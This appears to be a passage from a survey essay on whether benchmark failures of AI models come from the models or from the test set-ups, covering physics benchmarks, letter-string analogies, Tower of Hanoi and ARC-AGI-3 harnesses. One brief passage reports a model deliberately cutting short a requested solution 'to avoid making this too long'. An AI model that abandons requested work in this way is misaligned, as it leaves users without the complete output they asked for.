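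The children's results show how much difficulty the game itself can add. Babies can pull in an object with a string at about 42 weeks, but children of 6 to 10 did badly on two tasks in which they had to drag food out of a danger zone with a hook. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the game made this harder because the hook was too big to see all at once and the player could push but not pull. The children also fell into two loose groups by how often they played joystick-controlled games, rather than by age. If the game can hide an ability that the children almost certainly have, it could also hide that ability in a machine.

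Voudouris and colleagues guarded against the most basic form of this problem by excluding children and agents who did badly on the four simplest tasks, which required only steering towards food and avoiding hazards. This removed seven children. But a player who can steer across an open arena may still struggle to line up a block with a post, so the later tasks still depend partly on steering skill.

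The agents in that study had trained in the arena and were not language models. Mecattaf and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three attempts at each of the same 40 tasks. A model received an image of the arena and replied with commands: "Go" to move a number of steps, "Turn" to rotate by a number of degrees and "Think" to write down a plan. It then received another image. The models passed some of the tasks that involved simple steering or choosing the better reward, but few of the others. The children did better than the models at every level of difficulty, and no model did better than the ten best agents from the competition.

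Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack some of the children's physical common sense, but they list several obstacles that only the models faced. The models saw nothing while a command was running, so a model that turned around could miss food to one side. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, because each set cost money. They also couldn't adjust their course continuously, as the children and agents could, so they often lined up almost correctly and then went past the food.

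The prompt may have contributed to these near misses. It told models not to turn by less than 25 degrees, although the game allowed turns of 6 degrees. If the food is 20 steps away and the model is facing 12 degrees to one side of it, going straight ahead will miss by about four steps:

20 × sin 12° ≈ 4.2

A model could get round the rule by making a large turn one way and a slightly smaller one back, but the prompt didn't mention this.

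The same prompt also helped with the physics by stating that transparent walls block movement, that grey blocks are heavy but will move if you run into them, and that you can't get back onto a blue path after stepping off it. The two best competition agents had kept crashing into a transparent barrier with food on the other side, so the sentence about transparent walls supplied part of what that task was testing. The prompt therefore made the test harder in one respect and easier in another, and the total score doesn't show which effect was larger.

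In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models a worked example to match the two-minute video the children had watched. The example made no consistent difference on the three easiest levels. Unfamiliarity with the game therefore probably wasn't the main obstacle on those levels, although a model can read a demonstration and still aim badly.

These results are fair evidence that the three models couldn't control a character well with those commands, but weak evidence about the models' physical common sense, and weaker still about models from 2026. Mecattaf and colleagues propose training models on simple navigation first. If that training raised scores on tasks with hidden food and tools as well as on steering, it would suggest that the commands had been a large part of the problem.

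### Pictures and video in 2026

Testers can avoid movement commands by using pictures, and recent studies have tested the newest models this way. In *DominoBench*, Ferrara (2026) used a physics simulator to build chain reactions out of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. He gave 30 models still images of the scenes and asked who would die if someone pushed the first ball. In one scene, a small ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, and spikes hang over a person labelled C. The seesaw tips and the spikes hit C if the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide, but C survives if it is 1.5 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 got both versions wrong.

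Every scene has a twin like this, in which a small change reverses one person's fate, so a model that can't tell the twins apart scores 50% on that person. Without help, the frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right at most 75% of the time and got everything right in both scenes in at most 40% of pairs.

Ferrara then tried to find out which step the models were missing, much as Pi and colleagues had with the transparent container. Telling a model which part of the scene would decide the outcome helped little. When he wrote out the deciding calculation and its inputs, but not the result, the frontier models were right about the person 80% to 92% of the time. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates, without hints, raised the scores of the Claude 5.5 models by at most 6 points, so misreading the picture explains few of their mistakes. The models could do the calculation,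 but they didn't work out for themselves which calculation to do or what numbers to use.

The full hint is an accommodation only if the test is meant to measure whether a model can apply a physical formula, because predicting what will happen also requires finding the right quantity. Some inputs, such as a ball's speed when it reaches a ledge, aren't visible in a still image, so an unaided model would have to derive them from the stated rules.

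DominoBench is also a demanding standard for common sense. The twins differ by a quarter to three quarters of a square, and many people would struggle to judge by eye whether a slightly wider counterweight keeps a seesaw level. Ferrara's results are good evidence that these models can't reliably predict finely balanced chain reactions without help. They are weaker evidence of whether a model knows that a cup near the edge of a table may fall, or of how well a model would do if it could write and run its own simulation, since the models had to answer without such tools.

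*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on everyday judgements. It tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and video, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The models wrote their own answers, and Claude Opus 5 marked them against criteria written by people. The table gives the scores for the four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
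|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Time and causes | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Social | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Abstract | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score. When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos, its score on the physical questions fell to 5.5%, so it wasn't answering from the wording alone.

The gap of about 41 points on physical questions is large, but Guo and colleagues chose the questions in a way that favours people. They kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, and only 15% of the original questions remained. People were therefore bound to do well, and the test contains no questions that models answer easily but people find confusing. This selection doesn't explain why the models did so badly on the remaining questions. A robot that has to work alongside people should probably be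 tested on what people find obvious.

Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models. The physical questions were not unusually hard for the models, so these results again do not support the view that models have a special problem with objects.

Guo and colleagues sorted the models' wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something not shown and only 5% to faulty logic. This seems to conflict with Ferrara's finding that exact coordinates barely helped. The scenes may explain part of the difference, since DominoBench has simple drawings on a grid, while Guo and colleagues used photographs and video, in which size and direction are harder to judge. They also count misjudging the size of a gap as a failure of perception, although in a question about parking that judgement is arguably part of the physical reasoning. Ferrara's evidence about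 causes is stronger, because he removed the suspected obstacle and measured what changed, whereas Guo and colleagues classified errors after the fact. Running their questions with an accurate written description of each scene would be a good next step.

Models also did poorly in other studies of video. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), the best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 0.50 out of 1 for the correctness of its answers to physics problems. *PhysMRV* (2026) notes that a model can correctly identify the objects and actions in a video and still miss a violation of basic physical laws, which suggests that better visual recognition alone won't solve the problem.

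### Where the gap has closed

These results show that current models are worse than people at many physical judgements from pictures and video, but not that models lack physical reasoning. GPT-6 Astra got more than half of the physical questions right in its own words, which a model without physical reasoning would be unlikely to do. Models are also improving fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 26.3% on the same questions, about half of GPT-6 Astra's score.

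In text, GPT-4o was already close to people. It scored a few points below them on the simpler INTUIT stories and matched them on the harder ones. These results don't cover every kind of verbal puzzle, and GPT-4o was clearly worse than people at reasoning about what objects do.

A gap has also closed in video, though not for a language model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, tested V-JEPA2, a network that learns from video, on 1,200 clips from a benchmark called Physion. The task is to watch the start of a scene and predict whether two objects will touch. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of the network with about 8,000 other clips. It was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people. The similar averages conceal large differences between types of scene:

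| Scene | V-JEPA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |

The network's majority answer differed from people's on 26.4% of the clips. When Li and colleagues split the human participants into two halves, the halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8%. A majority vote among dozens of people hides most individual disagreement, so the 4.8% figure makes people look more alike than they are. But the network's answer was also a majority vote, over eight training runs, so the clips that are difficult for the network do seem to differ from those that are difficult for people.

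Li and colleagues think, on correlational evidence, that the network relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what happens next. Whatever its method, its average accuracy is a poor guide to particular uses. For predicting a chain of falling dominoes, the relevant figure is 58.2%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

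## Counting in tests of analogy: does the failure count?

Some tests of analogy seem to require counting, which language models have often done badly. In 2023, critics challenged a claim that GPT-3 could reason by analogy, because the model did poorly on problems that used a shuffled alphabet. The original researchers replied that these problems really tested whether a model can count.

### A letter-string problem, step by step

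Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in 1985 as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. They notice that the next letter of the alphabet has replaced the last letter, and they do the same to l. (Another possible answer is i j k e, which follows the rule "replace the last letter with e".)

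In the shuffled version, the tester supplies a made-up alphabet. In one example, the first 13 letters are x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the other 13 follow in the order a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

If b f z t changes to b f z n, what should p d i c change to?

1. Only the last letter of the first string changed, from t to n.
2. In the new alphabet, n comes right after t.
3. The last letter of the second string is c, and s comes right after c.
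4. So the answer is p d i s.

A solver might count at steps 2 and 3. She could number the letters, find that t is 9th and n is 10th, and add one to the position of c, which is 24th. But she could also look at which letter comes next, without using numbers.

In a harder version, the letter moves two places. If q a h v changes to q a h m, then k w b f should change to k w b t. The solver has to keep track of how many steps she has taken, but only up to two.

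### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students problems in the normal alphabet. The problems used six kinds of change: replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the previous one, adding a letter, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that doesn't belong, and sorting. In some problems, the second string also looked different from the first, for example with every letter doubled or the order reversed.

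GPT-3's overall odds of answering correctly were about 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem (the correlation was 0.7). In a further set, the model had to apply a change in letters to words, as in "a b c changes to a b d, so what does cold cool warm change to?" GPT-3 did well on these too, though less consistently. Webb and colleagues also tried three other kinds of analogy test, and concluded that GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings.

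### Shuffled alphabets

The normal alphabet appears all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) describes a way to check for this. A tester changes a familiar condition of a task but keeps the required reasoning the same. A model with a general method should then do about as well as before. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) applied this check to letter strings, and GPT-3 did poorly.

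Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and made alphabets out of ten symbols. The models answered 420 problems for each degree of shuffling, another 420 in the normal alphabet, and 40 with symbols. The 136 human participants solved 14 problems each. All the problems were of the simplest kind, in which the letter moves one place.

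| | Average accuracy across alphabets |
|---|---|
| People | 75.3% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

People did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' scores fell when letters moved, and fell sharply again with symbols. The averages include the normal alphabet, where the models also tended to do worse than people. This result differs from the earlier study's, partly because these participants did better than Webb and colleagues' students.

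Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could use the new alphabets at all, by asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time, but it often failed to solve analogies based on these relations.

### GPT-4 with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a solver has to convert letters into positions, and that GPT-4 fails because it counts badly. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python code.

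They used the fully shuffled alphabet above. The interval was one place in half of the problems and two places in the other half. Ninety-nine people each got six one-place problems, and another 97 each got six two-place problems. GPT-4 without code answered 300 of each type. With code it answered only 60 of each, because the researchers had to mark its long replies by hand.

The prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to use code or suggest that positions mattered, and nothing restricted what the code could do. According to Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions. But in the one full reply they print, code also applied the rule. GPT-4 first ran code to find the positions, then worked out in words that the last letter had moved two places. It then wrote more code, which added two to the position of f and assembled the answer.

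With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people. The error counts in the 2024 version imply that it solved 40 of the 60 one-place problems and 30 of the 60 two-place problems, or 58% overall.

The original comparison was flawed because the researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length. Webb and colleagues (2025) added two controls in the version published in PNAS Nexus. GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%, and the code version scored 22.5% when told not to run code. GPT-4 did somewhat better when asked to reason in words, but still did worse than people and worse than with code. These results are good evidence that running code caused most of the improvement. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 with code did almost as well with a new shuffled alphabet.

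### The argument from counting

In its strongest form, the defence of GPT-4 is:

1. Solving the shuffled problems requires counting.
2. GPT-4 counts badly.
3. Counting is not part of analogical reasoning.
4. So GPT-4's failure on these problems says nothing about its analogical reasoning.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject the first premise. They say that nobody has to know that p is the 21st letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the new alphabet. They also quote Hofstadter and Mitchell's original rule that arithmetic should play no role in letter-string problems. Their objection works for the one-place problems, the only kind in their first study, but is less convincing for the two-place problems.

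Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They say people also have to track how many times to apply "next", but may find this easy because they can look back at the alphabet. But the alphabet is in the model's prompt too. A better explanation might be that people can look several times before answering, whereas a model that has to answer at once can't work through the steps in writing.

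Comparing the different kinds of problem tests the first premise. Removing a repeated letter, as when b b f z t changes to b f z t, requires no counting and no knowledge of the alphabet. Adding a letter to the end requires finding the next one. If counting were the whole problem, models should keep up with people at removing a letter and fall behind at adding one. In Lewis and Mitchell's first study, no model was clearly worse than people at adding a letter, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were clearly worse at removing one. Adding a letter may be unusually easy for a model, since the answer is a longer stretch of the alphabet in the prompt, but counting can't explain the failures at removing one.

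Webb and colleagues tested the second premise by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in their shuffled alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time, although the correct answer was always between −2 and 2. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's near-perfect scores when another group asked it for the next letter. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, but they also asked different questions. A model can find the next letter by copying whatever follows the given one, but it has to produce a number to name an interval.

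Guessing among the possible intervals would have been right about a fifth of the time, so something may have been biasing GPT-4 towards wrong answers. The familiar alphabet is a plausible cause. If GPT-4 said that n comes six places before t, for example, it was counting correctly but in the normal alphabet instead of the shuffled one. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes solved analogies with the normal alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. A model that does this has trouble with unfamiliar orders, which is what the shuffled test was designed to detect.

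The third premise is true of counting itself, but the code did more than count. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), a study of models' internals, treats analogical reasoning as extracting a relation and then applying it, and finds that applying the relation is often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. By that definition, code that applies the rule does part of the task being tested.

Converting letters into numbers also undoes the shuffling. The first problem becomes "if 6 7 8 9 changes to 6 7 8 10, what should 21 22 23 24 change to?", which is in an order the model has seen many times. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms. GPT-4 deserves credit for choosing to do so without a hint. But if restating a problem is part of reasoning by analogy, GPT-4's failure to do it without code counts against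 its analogical reasoning. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, interprets the low scores on new alphabets similarly, as trouble with retrieval, abstraction and restating the problem.

So the code is an accommodation if the target ability is only finding the rule, and a modification if the target ability includes applying the rule in an unfamiliar order. Lewis and Mitchell say their test was meant to measure understanding of "next" and "previous" in the new alphabet, so the unaided score is the right one for their purpose.

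Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if counting caused the whole failure. With code, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to all 20 problems about correcting a letter and 14 of the 20 about sorting. Of these 34 wrong answers, 22 followed a valid alternative rule, so they are weak evidence of bad reasoning. In one sorting problem, for example, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j. The official answer is the sorted string, j r q a h, but someone who thinks the rule is to swap the second and fourth letters will answer h a q r j.

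Another set of errors fits the counting explanation better. In one kind of two-place problem, GPT-4 had to add the letter two places after the string's last letter. It got nine of ten wrong because it assumed an interval of one without running code to check, and got the tenth right when it ran the code. But finding the rule includes noticing that the interval is two, so even these errors aren't purely about counting.

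Digit matrices, which don't depend on positions in an alphabet, also provide evidence. They are three-by-three grids of numbers in which the solver works out a pattern and fills in the missing cell, normally the last one. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the altered ones. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine trials of a simple check. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its accuracy (79.2%), so unfamiliar symbols alone don't make the model fail. Moving the blank may add a separate demand, because the model can no longer answer by continuing the grid from where it stops.

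Trouble with counting therefore probably explains part of GPT-4's failure, especially on the two-place problems. The failure is still evidence that GPT-4, when answering without code, couldn't reliably apply a simple relation in an unfamiliar order, but not that it couldn't reason by analogy at all.

### Do newer models still fail?

There seem to be no published results for reasoning models from 2025 or 2026 on shuffled letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell left such models for future work, and the title of their second paper's journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), mentions only GPT models. Models that write out long reasoning would probably do better than GPT-4, and many can also run code. But this is a guess, because reasoning in words only narrowed the gap between GPT-4 and people.

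The closest evidence comes from a task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) that requires sorting words in a new alphabetical order. Some models identified the new order correctly but still sorted the words in English order. The task involves no analogy, so the familiarity of the English alphabet can cause errors by itself.

Small models can still fail in the normal alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, after two worked examples, two small open models had largely learned to replace the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the previous letter of the alphabet was harder, and one of the models, a Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. These problems don't require numbering a shuffled alphabet, so a low score on the shuffled version isn't necessarily caused by trouble with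 counting.

### Separating counting from analogy

A tester could find out how much each skill matters by giving the same model four kinds of question about the same shuffled alphabet:

| | One place (no counting) | Two places (counting) |
|---|---|---|
| No analogy | Which letter comes right after c? | Which letter comes two places after f? |
| Analogy | b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ? | q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ? |

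If counting is the only obstacle, the model should fail both questions on the right and pass both on the left. If it has trouble with analogy in an unfamiliar order, it should fail both questions in the bottom row, even though it passes the first question in the top row. Existing results suggest that GPT-4 had both problems, but those results come from different versions of the model and different alphabets.

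The tester should also ask the model whether n comes right after t. Lewis and Mitchell checked only whether the model could find a letter's neighbour, which it must do to apply the rule. To discover the rule, the model has to recognise that two given letters are neighbours, and it might be much worse at that.

She could then replace the code with a more limited aid, a list of neighbouring letters in random order, with entries such as "after c comes s" and "after t comes n". The list would spare the model from searching the alphabet, but it wouldn't turn the letters into numbers or apply the rule. If the model then solved the one-place analogies as well as people do, searching the alphabet would have been the obstacle. If it still failed, neither searching nor counting could explain the failure.

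## Output length and memory between steps: limits of the ability or of the set-up?

GPT-4 solved more letter-string problems when it could run code, so its low score was partly due to not having that tool. The software around a model also limits how much text the model can produce and, in a task with many steps, what information it receives from earlier steps. Both limits have led to disputes about whether the model or the set-up caused a failure.

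### The collapse on long puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves, M(*n*), is therefore

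M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The procedure stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). In the other three, models had to swap rows of red and blue checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, and get actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained any illegal move.

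Ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Both kinds of model scored close to zero beyond a certain size, which was about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

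### Too little room and an impossible crossing

A reply published the same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the set-up had caused the failures. It credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens. The solution for 12 disks fits, at about 41,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 takes about 82,000 and the one for 15 about 328,000. Even a model that reasoned perfectly would therefore have failed with 13 or more disks.

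A worse problem is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and marked every answer wrong, so a model would have failed even if it had correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible.

Lawsen also argued that models sometimes stop on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admitted that there were too few trials for reliable statistics.

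### What still failed after the corrections

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and kept the river puzzle below six pairs, but the collapse remained. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where writing out the moves takes only about 1,300 or 2,600 tokens. They typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so moves with ten.

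Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. This could explain why an answer breaks off early, but not why it contains an illegal move near the beginning. Neither of Lawsen's main objections explains the failures on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Models went wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

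Long answers are also fragile, because a single slip spoils them. If a model gets each move right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right with probability

P(no mistakes) = *q*^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly with an independent probability of *q* = 0.99, its chance of completing the shortest solution without an error falls from 73% for five disks to 8% for eight and less than 0.01% for ten. A model with the same accuracy per move at every size could therefore seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle as disks are added.

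But a constant rate of slips per move doesn't fit the results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same rate would give about 66% with eight disks, but the model scored close to zero. Each move therefore seems to become harder when there are more disks, perhaps because the model has more positions to keep track of. Random sampling of tokens isn't the main cause of the failures, since DeepSeek R1 also failed at eight disks with the temperature set to zero. With sampling, it got 18.2% of those puzzles right.

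Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, and the collapse still came at about the same point. So finding the procedure wasn't the obstacle, which agrees with Lawsen's result that models could write it as a program. Both sets of results indicate that the models knew the method but couldn't reliably write out a long solution, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

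Giving models a procedure for the checkers puzzle didn't help either, but this is weaker evidence that they can't follow instructions. The procedure was to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution itself.

Whether the program is a fair substitute for the list of moves depends on the target ability. Shojaee and colleagues compare writing the program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. If the target is carrying out a procedure accurately over many steps, the program is a modification, because a computer carries out the steps. The program is also so well known that a model could write it from memory. If the target is getting the disks moved by any means, writing a program is the sensible way. Neither study tested people, many of whom would probably make a mistake in 255 moves.

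A better test would show the model a position from the middle of the ten-disk solution and ask only for the next move. The answer would take about ten tokens, so output length couldn't be the obstacle. If the model did as well as it does with five disks, the problem would be producing the long list. A worse result would mean that the larger puzzle is harder for it. The models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so a new test might give a different result simply because models have improved.

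### Games without instructions

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over memory between steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small computer games from the nonprofit that maintains the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

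Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. A model is told "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", how to submit an action, and that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. In the grammar test, the lack of instructions was an obstacle that had little to do with grammar. Here, coping without instructions is part of the target ability, because the foundation wants to measure how efficiently a player explores, works out the rules, identifies a goal and plans. Explaining the rules would therefore be a modification.

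Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes (*a*) compared with a human baseline (*h*):

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that a model gets little credit for trying everything until something works. But the official tests stop a model at five times the human baseline to save money, so a model that needed 100 actions would score zero on that level.

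Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A cap on each level's score limits how much a model can gain by beating the human baseline, and the total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model has completed. A model could therefore score 38% by completing a few levels efficiently or many levels inefficiently.

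The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. People who don't complete a level score nothing for it, so the average person would score well below 100%.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

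### What the model remembers

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. That still seemed low for a model that had beaten much longer commercial games, so OpenAI looked into the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and the brief notes in its replies. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

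OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

This 38.3% isn't comparable with the 7.8% because the two scores come from different games. The official leaderboard uses 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI used the 25 public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. The settings therefore raised the score on the same games by a factor of 2.9, as stated in OpenAI's title. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would give a factor of 4.9.

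The same problem affects the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the official leaderboard. The two models were tested on different games and with different harnesses.

The gain from 13.3% to 38.3% is good evidence that scores under the official harness understated the model's ability. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the harness imposed a limit on models that people didn't face. The added memory also contained only what the model had seen, done or worked out for itself, so it gave the model no new information about the game.

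The official harness carried over the model's whole reply, and the prompt included this information, so a model could have written itself better notes. Requiring this is reasonable when testing whether a model can manage its own memory. But OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning that stays available, and the harness didn't keep that reasoning available. A low score under those conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model can't work out how a game operates.

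OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. If that is right, GPT-5.6 Sol was less than ten points behind a typical person, a much smaller gap than when it scored 7.8%.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's features to preserve private reasoning and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results by reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons.

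| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 60 at medium effort.

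More reasoning made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences there between scores of 98.4% and 99.9% may be luck. A plausible explanation is that a model without access to its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every step, so it benefits from thinking harder each time. Higher effort also cost less, because the model needed fewer actions.

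The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also notes that, in ARC Prize's data, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none". If the model did little private reasoning in that run, the harness had little of it to preserve. The benefit may then have come mostly from how the harness handled the rest of the history, or from reasoning the model wrote in its visible replies. Testing each feature separately would help settle this, since OpenAI and ARC Prize both changed the features together in their experiments.

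The Provider Adapter harness doesn't seem to make the games easy for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3% with the same kind of settings, which suggests that memory alone doesn't solve the games, though the comparison isn't exact because the games were different. GPT-6 Astra also did far better than its predecessor when both used the Standard harness, with 62.7% against 7.8%. As The Next Web notes, that is the fair comparison between the two models, but many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead.

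### General settings and hand-built harnesses

Testers could get almost any score if they allowed every kind of harness. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made, so its score measures nothing about the model.

After OpenAI published its July results, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objected to harnesses made for it but accepted general-purpose settings, The Decoder reported. His conditions were that the company hadn't created the settings for these games and offered them to everyone who uses its API, the interface through which outside software uses a model. He acknowledged that companies with different settings would no longer face identical conditions, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

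The foundation's best example of what it wants to exclude is a harness from researchers at Duke University that lets a model write Python code to search the record of its past actions. The researchers developed it on three public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on BP35 it scored 0% both times.

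*ARC-AGI-3* treats this contrast as evidence that a hand-built harness works on games its makers have seen and fails on unfamiliar ones. But the paper also says that neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games used to develop the harness. If so, the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. TR87 may have resembled the three development games more closely than BP35 did, but the two scores alone don't show that.

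Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87 with the harness, so it could read the grid and issue commands well enough to play. Its zero without the harness therefore wasn't due to the format. But the 97.1% doesn't show how much of the strategy came from the model and how much from the researchers who decided what the model should do with its history.

Chollet's line is useful for ruling out this kind of help, since a setting that a company developed for all its customers is unlikely to contain hints about a particular game. But a setting made for general use can still do part of the task, just as code, a general-purpose tool, did in the letter-string problems. A company could also adjust a general setting after seeing how it affects a popular benchmark.

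The line between model and harness will also move, so a harness that the rules exclude one year may be part of what people call "the model" the next. The foundation expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside companies' products. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a technique for outside users and became part of OpenAI's o1.

### The model or the system?

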